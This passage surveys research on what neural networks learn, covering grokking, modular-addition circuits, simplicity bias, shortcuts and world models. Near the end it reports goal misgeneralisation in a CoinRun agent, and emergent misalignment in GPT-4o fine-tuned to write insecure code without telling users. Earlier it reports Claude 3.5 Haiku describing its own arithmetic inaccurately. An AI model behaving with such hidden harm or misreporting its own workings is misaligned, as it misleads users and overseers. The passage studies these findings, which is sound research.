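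Researchers often look for a latent state with a probe, a simple function trained to read a quantity such as position from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is fairly weak evidence of a latent state because the pixels of the video already contain the angle. Hasson and colleagues add that a readable variable may be a by-product of the training data that the network does not use to extrapolate. To show that the network uses the variable, researchers have to change the internal values so that the probe reads a different angle, and check whether the predicted frame changes to match. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* is more optimistic, and predicts that with enough data, direct fitting will produce representations that approximate the objects and scenes behind the images.

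A network can represent the state correctly without having learned the law that governs how it changes. It might only store what usually follows each combination of angle and speed, for the lengths it has seen and under Earth's gravity. Testing it under different conditions can show whether it has learned the law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test based on how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data, and reports a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately but produced a nonsensical law of force. For small arithmetic tasks, researchers can sometimes identify the mechanism from the weights, as they have in studies of grokking, a delayed change from memorising to generalising.

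Evidence for a law also covers only the range of conditions tested. If a network had learned $\ddot\theta = -(g/L)\,\theta$, without the sine, its accelerations would be only 0.5% too large at 10°, and it would pass tests with new pendulum lengths or the Moon's gravity as long as the swings stayed small. At 60°, the accelerations would be 21% too large.

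## Algorithms found inside trained networks

An untrained network contains no laws of motion or rules of arithmetic, so it can use such a mechanism only if training builds one. Training does not always do this. A very wide network can fit its data while its weights barely change from their random initial values, in which case it relies on the features those values happened to provide.

### Fixed features and learned features

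The linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel describes networks of this kind. How far the parameters move depends largely on the scale of the output. Suppose a model outputs $\alpha w^2$, $w$ starts at 1, and the output has to rise by 1. With $\alpha = 30$, $w$ only has to grow to 1.017. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it has to grow to 3.32, but the linear approximation gives 6.

Width can have the same effect. If each of $n$ hidden units adds its value times $1/\sqrt n$ to the output, and every unit shifts by $\delta$ in the useful direction, the output changes by $\sqrt n\,\delta$. With 10,000 units, a shift of 0.01 in each changes the output by 1. If the factor is $1/n$, the output changes only by $\delta$, so every unit has to shift by 1 to produce the same change.

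Researchers call training "lazy" when the internal features stay fixed and "rich" when they change. Simon and colleagues reproduced a 2019 experiment in which the same network can train either way. They trained a network with 200 ReLU units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew a lot and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved.

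Networks with fixed features generalise well only if those features suit the target. Suppose an input has 1,000 coordinates and the target is the product of two of them. A kernel that treats all coordinates alike does not favour this pair over the other 499,499, so it needs on the order of 500,000 examples. A network in the rich regime can strengthen its weights on the two relevant coordinates and largely ignore the rest. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernel methods for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. They also cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear, so the lazy regime may still matter in practice. Pretraining has presumably built most of the useful features by then.

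Changes in a network's internal values are necessary but not sufficient for feature learning. To show that the new features form an algorithm, researchers have to analyse the trained network's components.

### Memorising first and generalising later

The most thoroughly studied case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but performs badly on new cases for a long time before it learns to generalise. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic tasks.

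Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network had 512 units in its feed-forward layer and roughly 227,000 parameters in total, or 59 for each training pair. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 57 comes after 56.

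The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The same happened with all five random starting points.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished weights. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where the whole number $k$ sets how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. It stores the point as a cosine and a sine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and going past 113 just means going around again. With $w = 2\pi k/113$, the attention and feed-forward layers combine the two points by the identities

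$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

The last step scores every candidate answer $c$ by

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

For the correct answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. The main network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single value of $k$ would barely work. The correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could reverse them. If the five values have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. For 100 + 20, the answer 7 scores 5 and its neighbour 8 scores about −2. The closest rivals are 23 and 104, which are 16 steps away around the circle. (The actual network gives the five values somewhat different weights.)

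### Testing whether the network uses it

The first sign of this algorithm was that the embeddings, the attention pattern and the activity of individual units all varied periodically with the input numbers. The network could show this periodicity without using it to compute its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's internal values and measured the loss.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
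|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the outputs except the five key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the parts that belong to the algorithm improved the predictions, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

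This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the interventions had the effects that the proposed algorithm predicts. The description is slightly incomplete, since a weighted sum of the five cosines leaves 5% of the variation in the outputs unexplained and 79 units did not fit the simple formulas well. Results for other depths, training fractions and prime numbers were broadly similar.

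### Why generalisation comes late

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could follow it through training. At each stage they measured how well the network did on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, which indicates how much it relied on memorisation. They also measured how well it did with only the key frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the training and test losses hardly changed, but the network relied increasingly on the trigonometric algorithm. The test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the memorised solution disappeared. The algorithm had therefore formed well before test accuracy improved.

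Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to drive both changes. In this experiment, it multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step. Without gradient updates to offset the decay, a weight falls to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and to 0.03% after 8,000. The trigonometric algorithm fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Weaker weight decay delayed generalisation, and without any regularisation this network never generalised. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together, so there was no delay.

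Varma and colleagues proposed a more general version of this explanation in 2023. In their version, the more efficient solution is the one that makes more confident predictions for a given total size of the weights. Each additional training pair is one more thing to memorise, while the algorithm stays the same, so the algorithm becomes more efficient than memorisation above some critical amount of data. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), several other studies have also tried to explain grokking by a critical dataset size.

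Other accounts of grokking do not depend on weight decay. Thilak and colleagues attribute it to an instability in adaptive optimisers that may act as a hidden regulariser. Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network first fits its data lazily, using its initial features, and learns better features only later. They produced grokking in a two-layer network without regularisation. Liu and colleagues emphasise the size of the initial weights, which also affects how lazily a network trains. The modular-addition network trained without random batches and made steady progress towards the algorithm. This does not match another suggestion, that SGD moves at random among perfect fits until it finds one that generalises.

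Several of these mechanisms could be real. Regularisation was necessary for grokking in the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, but it can't be necessary in every case. *Beyond Progress Measures* cites experiments that found the delay in other deep networks, although some researchers had suspected that it occurred only in transformers.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

Similar networks can solve the same task with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023), the "Clock" is the algorithm that adds angles, and the "Pizza" is the one that starts from the average of the two points.

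A clock face with the numbers 0 to 11 shows how this can work. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all pairs with this sum have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8. The line is therefore enough to identify the answer, and finding it doesn't require multiplying sines and cosines. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs.

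Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Networks often contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm working in parallel, and some used more complicated solutions. Because the two algorithms compute the same function, a preference for simple *functions* cannot explain which one a network learns.

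### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, proposes that cases like modular addition are examples of what deep learning does in general. Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits given data. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each act on only a few inputs. He hypothesises that gradient descent finds simple programs of this kind, and so approximates Solomonoff's ideal learner with a manageable amount of computation.

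Besides modular addition, his direct evidence comes from an image recogniser called InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced how units for edges and curves feed into units for wheels and windows, which in turn feed into a unit for cars. Furman accepts that such clean examples are rare and could be exceptions, so he adds three indirect arguments:

- Networks of practical size can represent functions of a million pixels, which would be impossible if those functions had no structure. Furman thinks that the structure is compositional, because the known functions that deep networks represent far more cheaply than shallow ones are built up step by step.
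- The same network generalises on real labels and memorises random ones. This is what one would expect if it looks for a short program and has to settle for something like a lookup table when there isn't one.
- Networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, as if they were converging on the same few good solutions.

These arguments are weaker than the direct evidence because each has a plausible explanation that does not involve programs. The Gaussian process in Wilson's comparison also distinguishes real labels from random ones, although its features are fixed and nothing in it resembles an algorithm. Results on depth show what networks can represent, but not what they learn. Similar representations could reflect the statistics of similar data.

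Furman says that two basic problems are unsolved. The first is to define a program inside a network. Programs are discrete but parameters are continuous, so one can gradually change a network that clearly implements one program into a network that clearly implements another without crossing an obvious boundary. He hopes that singular learning theory can help here. The second is to explain why small downhill steps would lead to simple programs so much faster than even simplified versions of Solomonoff's learner, which take exponential time.

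In the comments, a reader called Artemy pointed out that all networks with the same architecture are already programs of the same length, and suggested that training finds simple functions rather than short programs. Whether a network uses a lookup table or trigonometry makes no difference to its test accuracy if the answers are the same. Furman replied that it matters for training, because two networks that compute the same function can have different gradients and so develop differently. The distinction between the Clock and the Pizza supports his reply, but it also counts against a simple version of his hypothesis, in which the shortest program determines what every network learns.

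Another commenter, Mixa, described an experiment in which gradient descent missed a compact solution. The networks had to answer $k$ easy questions about images and report whether the number of "yes" answers was odd. They stopped learning at around $k = 4$, but reached $k = 20$ when given intermediate targets for the individual questions. Furman agreed that gradient descent cannot find every short program. For example, some short programs generate output that looks random, and any method that learned them efficiently could break encryption.

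This is a substantial concession, because it means that the preferred programs are those that gradient descent can reach step by step, and nobody can yet predict which ones these are. Artemy also noted that architecture and data augmentation affect how well networks generalise, which suggests that networks need more than a universal preference for short programs.

A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab at first thought the hypothesis added little to the familiar idea that programs are fancy curves. After Furman explained it further, the commenter found it almost obvious, but expected networks to be about as modular as living organisms, with many odd connections between parts. The commenter also expected networks to find fairly simple solutions rather than the simplest ones.

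### Arithmetic in language models

Language models are a harder test because they learn arithmetic from text along with everything else. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models add and subtract using a "bag of heuristics". They changed internal values to find out which parts mattered for arithmetic, then examined the individual units. A small share of the units were responsible for most of the arithmetic. Each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as one of them falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of the answers that fit the pattern.

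Such rules can together produce a right answer that none could produce alone. For 47 + 38, one unit might support all answers from 80 to 89 and another all answers that end in 5, so only 85 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of these rules explained most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic, and were already the main source of that accuracy early in training. They concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor use one robust algorithm. A model that works this way can be accurate on problems where enough of its rules apply and still fail on others.

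Anthropic researchers found something similar in 2025 when they traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, another determined its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, which did not match what the researchers had found.

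In the same year, however, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models place numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and add them with a version of the Clock. This description partly overlaps with the bag of heuristics, although the two seem to contradict each other. If a unit responds to the last digit of a sum, its activity repeats every ten numbers, so researchers can describe it as either a rule about last digits or a wave with period 10. The Clock for modular addition also combines partial evidence, as a bag of heuristics does, because each frequency alone barely separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong one.

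A more useful distinction is how wide a range of inputs each part of a network handles. The five frequencies in the modular-addition network apply in the same way to every pair of numbers, which is why they also work for pairs outside the training set. A unit that responds only when a number is between 40 and 50 needs counterparts for all the other ranges. Comparing a model's accuracy on common and rare numbers would therefore reveal more about what it has learned than deciding whether to call that an algorithm.

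### Where researchers find clean structure

Some circuits in language models are easy to explain as procedures. An induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalska" and later "Marta", it raises the probability of "Kowalska". This works even for names that never occurred in training, so the mechanism is more than a stored association.

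Researchers now have tools for much larger models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal values as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). More recent methods replace parts of the model with an approximate copy made of such features and trace how one feature influences another. Anthropic's analysis of 36 + 59 used such a method. Its results depend on how closely the copy matches the original, because the two may use different circuits.

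Barez and colleagues list several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never become active, duplicated features, and features that change with the random seed used in training. They also mention recent calls for claims about circuits to be falsifiable and reproducible, and say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for safety problems that behavioural tests handle poorly.

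The published successes are not a representative sample of what networks learn. Modular addition has an exact answer and a known mathematical structure. Nanda and colleagues used a network with one layer, no layer normalisation and strong weight decay, and still needed a lot of manual work. They point out that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits. Researchers are also more likely to publish a circuit they can explain than a failed attempt to explain one.

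Furman accepts that the clean cases are unusually easy to read, but thinks that messier networks may contain programs that current tools cannot recognise. He compares this to a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a chip that ran Atari games. Measuring and disabling individual transistors did not reveal how the chip worked, even though it was running programs.

The comparison shows that a failed search is weak evidence against hidden structure. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test, because researchers can count clean circuits as support without counting messy ones as evidence against it. In a better test, researchers would choose behaviours before anyone knows how easy they are to explain. They would then report how much of each behaviour the recovered circuits reproduce, including the cases where they found nothing interpretable.

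## When the easiest predictive feature is the wrong one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour works except for polar bears, while a rule based on shape almost always works. If the training photographs contain no polar bears, both rules fit them equally well. A network that relies on colour has learned a shortcut that will fail on polar bears. A preference for simple functions usually helps on new cases from the same source, but here it makes learning the shortcut more likely.

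### A simple feature next to complex ones

In real photographs it is hard to say which feature is simpler, so Shah and colleagues built data where they could count the thresholds each feature needs to separate the two classes. Each input had 50 features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself. In the simple feature, positive examples lay between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

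To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once barely changed the network's predictions or its confidence in them. The same happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide network did not use as many as 249 complex features. When the simple feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the complex features.

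An image version gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photographs.

More surprisingly, networks also relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made it uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited the accuracy possible from this feature alone to 95%. The complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted every label. Networks of six sizes reached test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. Searching over step sizes, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help. In this case the simplicity bias reduced accuracy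 even in distribution.

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained on one single-threshold feature, one three-band feature and many noise inputs. After a few steps, the weights on the single-threshold feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, even if the classes are much closer together on the single-threshold feature. A maximum-margin classifier would use both features. The theorem does not contradict the maximum-margin results for gradient descent, because those describe the limit of infinite training.

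A network that depends on one feature is also easy to fool. Shah and colleagues found a single small change that made the predictions wrong for most inputs, and over 99% of that change was to the simple feature.

These data sets are deliberately extreme, with features that are easy to separate and very different in complexity. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

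### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known example in real image networks is their reported tendency to recognise objects by texture. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues used a neural network to make 1,280 images, across 16 classes, that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture.

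Two recent studies dispute this conclusion. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note that the texture in these images often covers the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage with networks. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that 20 people and several networks kept.

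| | Texture smoothed | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 64% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95% | 76% |

By this measure, the older network relied mainly on the shapes of small parts, and better training made it much less dependent on them. Some of the drop may come from the artificial edges that shuffling creates between the pieces. The modern training procedures also randomly change the images in ways that partly resemble the shuffling, which would give those networks an advantage.

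*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original scoring. The usual score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture, and measures the share that match the shape. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the painted images are also hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they identified only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average. Kim and colleagues made a new set with clearer shapes and textures. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one. Two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape.

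Newer studies that use conflicting images still find that conventional networks favour texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders mostly choose texture, and that training with language guidance moves them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. The doubts about conflicting images apply to both results. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original one: older image networks relied heavily on local detail, and this reliance depended greatly on how they were trained.

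### Equal test scores, different models

If several features predict the training labels, networks with the same test accuracy may be using different ones. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. It is another case of Breiman's Rashomon effect. They trained copies of an image network that differed only in their random seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones. Similarly, networks that diagnosed eye disease equally well from retinal photographs performed differently on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

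*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pairs of generated pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, for instance, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Since the pieces are identical, a model can get both pictures right only by using their arrangement. Guessing would succeed on less than 2% of pairs.

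Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained on labelled images and the other, SigLIP, on images with text. The first scored 76.35% on ImageNet and solved 23.61% of the anagrams. SigLIP scored slightly lower on ImageNet, at 74.96%, but solved 77.78% of the anagrams, so it was much better at using the arrangement. The models also differ in their training data and objective, which makes this comparison less controlled than the one with random seeds. It still shows that we can infer little from a single accuracy figure about which features a model uses.

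### What a feature costs and what it saves

A preference for simplicity does not by itself determine when a network will give up a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the amount of data decides this. They treat learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. As when Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, the message consists of a prediction rule and corrections to its predictions:

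$$\text{total length} = L(p) + N \times (\text{average bits per label}).$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. A label that the rule gives probability $q$ again takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Only the corrections grow with the data, so a more complicated rule is worthwhile only once there are enough examples, as in singular learning theory.

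In their experiments, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each digit was red or green, and the colour matched the label in 75% of images. A rule that uses colour therefore needs 0.81 bits per label, and a perfect rule based on the digit's shape needs none. Suppose that describing the colour rule takes 20 bits and describing the shape rule takes 1,000. (These two lengths are invented to keep the sums easy.)

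| Rule | Description | Bits per label | Total for 500 examples | Total for 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 1 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Colour | 20 | 0.81 | 426 | 1,643 |
| Digit shape | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The colour rule gives the shortest description of the data from about 106 examples to about 1,208, where $20 + 0.811N = 1{,}000$. Beyond that, the shape rule gives the shortest description, so here more data leads towards the robust feature. A more reliable shortcut delays the switch. If colour matched the label 95% of the time, the switch would come at about 3,400 examples. If colour always matched, the colour rule would make no errors, and no amount of data would cause a switch.

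More data can also lead *away* from the robust feature. In another version of the task, the images came equally often from two environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 50 patterns that belonged to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the environment and then read the label from the colour. The digit's shape gave the right label only 85% of the time, because Marty and colleagues had flipped the rest. If describing the rule with patterns takes 5,000 bits, the totals are:

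| Rule | Description | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 4,000 examples | Total for 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Digit shape | 1,000 | 0.61 | 1,610 | 3,439 | 7,098 |
| Patterns and colour | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The shape rule gives the shortest message between about 2,600 and 6,600 examples. With more data, the shortest message uses the patterns, which won't help in a new environment where the patterns are different. Limiting the data can therefore favour the more robust shape rule. But this range may not exist. If the pattern rule took only 2,000 bits, it would give a shorter message than guessing with fewer examples than the shape rule needs, so the shape rule would never give the shortest message.

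Marty and colleagues estimated the description lengths from how quickly a network learns each feature by itself. They added up the extra bits the network needed for each new label, compared with the fully trained network. If a feature needs one extra bit per label for the first 100 examples and none after that, its description length is 100 bits. They then trained networks on all the features together and found the point where shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The switch came earlier when the colours were noisier and later when there were more patterns.

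This prediction is fairly good, but "simple" means "quick for this kind of network to learn". The theory therefore does not explain why one feature is simpler than another. The networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, while the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues used only small networks with two hidden layers, and features that are easy to separate. They accept that real features overlap and often predict only part of the label.

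The same arithmetic may explain the strangest result of Shah and colleagues, in which networks relied on a feature that was 95% accurate when perfect ones were available. The noisy feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.1 bits each. Suppose a perfect but more complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe. It would beat guessing after about 1,000 examples, but would beat the noisy feature only after about 10,000. A training set between these sizes would be large enough for a network to learn the complex feature if it were the only one available, but too small for the network to choose it over the simple one. If this explanation is right, the networks should switch to the complex feature when they have enough data.

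### An agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions, so the ambiguity is about what the agent learns to pursue. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

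Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent under the new conditions, but its behaviour no longer earns the reward. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two goals. In the compression account, this is the case where the shortcut makes no errors.

The experiment shows the ambiguity more clearly than its cause. Going right is plausibly easier to learn than recognising a coin, because it works even in frames where no coin is visible. But Langosco and colleagues did not measure beforehand how complex the two behaviours were, and "go to the end" is only their description of what the agent does.

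### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a language model creates a similar ambiguity. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

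The training examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a general one, to behave badly. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The answers contained the same kind of code, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. Something about the conduct the examples implied, not just the code, must have affected how the model generalised.

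Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to measures of efficiency and stability. These measures resemble the preferences researchers have found in smaller networks for flat minima and for solutions that fit the data with small weights. The compression account suggests a similar conclusion. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the model has already learned part of their structure. A model trained on human writing presumably already represents malicious behaviour. Behaving maliciously everywhere could then take a smaller change than adding a condition that limits the behaviour to code. This is an analogy, since Marty and colleagues did not test language models.

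Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the step-size schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Some schedules raised the step size repeatedly, which can move training to a different solution. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss than the other and also behaved better on general questions. Such differences were small and shrank as the number of test questions grew. This is consistent with a strong preference for the general solution, but the search covered only one data set and a few schedules.

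Fine-tuning may cause some of the misalignment by partly erasing the model's earlier safety training, rather than by teaching it to generalise from bad examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones, which contain little misconduct to imitate, caused some. The effect also varied by question, and a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it.

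*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how robust emergent misalignment is. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was mostly an effect of answer length. Once the lengths were equal, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning selects among solutions that fit the examples equally well, but weaker evidence that it does so because of a general preference for simplicity.

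### Varied data, diverse solutions and different biases

The most direct remedy is to add training examples in which the shortcut fails. In the first digit task, with the same invented description lengths, the number of exceptions matters more than their share of the data. The switch to digit shape comes at about 12,100 examples (121 exceptions) if colour is wrong in 1% of images, and at about 3,400 examples (171 exceptions) if it is wrong in 5%. Langosco and colleagues similarly found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it.

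This requires knowing which shortcut to break. Variety can also introduce new clues, as in the task with two environments, where a network could learn to recognise each environment. Adding many more examples from the same few environments may then make the problem worse.

Training several models is useful only if they learn different things. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied entirely on the simplest feature in their data, because every member had the same bias. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading changes to the inputs, did not make networks use the complex features either. In 2022, Teney and colleagues instead trained a set of models together, with a penalty when their predictions responded to the inputs in similar ways. This pushes some models towards features that ordinary training would ignore. Someone still has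 to choose the right model, using either examples from the new conditions or knowledge of the problem.

Changing the bias itself works only if the change suits the task. Zhang and colleagues found that penalising high polynomial degree, which strengthens the preference for simple functions, helped in several kinds of task. But if the shortcut is the simpler feature, as in the data of Shah and colleagues, such a penalty should make a network even more likely to rely on it. The penalty would be more useful against complicated features, such as the memorised patterns.

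Researchers have tried other ways to make image networks rely more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) changes the training images to imitate how human vision develops. It measures the result with the ratio of shape to texture answers that Kim and colleagues criticise. That ratio can rise simply because a network gets worse at recognising texture. Doshi and colleagues found that training on images with altered textures, adversarial training and restricting how many units are active all raised the ratio, but hardly improved performance on the anagrams. The models that did best on the anagrams had learned from text or from unlabelled images.

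Shape is not always the right feature either. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network on satellite and aerial photographs, medical images and ordinary photographs. It relied most on texture for the aerial scenes, where fields and housing often differ in their surface pattern, and more on colour for the medical images, where colour can be a sign of disease.

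## Whether accurate predictors recover the states and laws behind their data

A network that relies on a shortcut fails visibly once someone moves the coin or changes the colour of the digits. A network that predicts accurately and has no obvious shortcut is harder to judge. It may have recovered the latent state behind its data, or even the law that governs it, or it may combine many separate regularities that happen to give the right answers. Researchers have three main ways to find out, and they mostly use them on games and simulated planets, where the true state is known exactly.

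| Test | What researchers do | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple function to read the state from the network's internal values | The network may not use the information, or the probe may compute the state itself |
| Consistency | Check that the outputs are possible in the true state, and that they agree whenever two inputs lead to the same state | The outputs may be consistent on one task without carrying over to another |
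| Adaptation | Train the network a little further on a new task that depends on the state, and see how it extrapolates | The further training may destroy information that the network had |

### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a 2025 paper, reports that the network has 25 million parameters and that over 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

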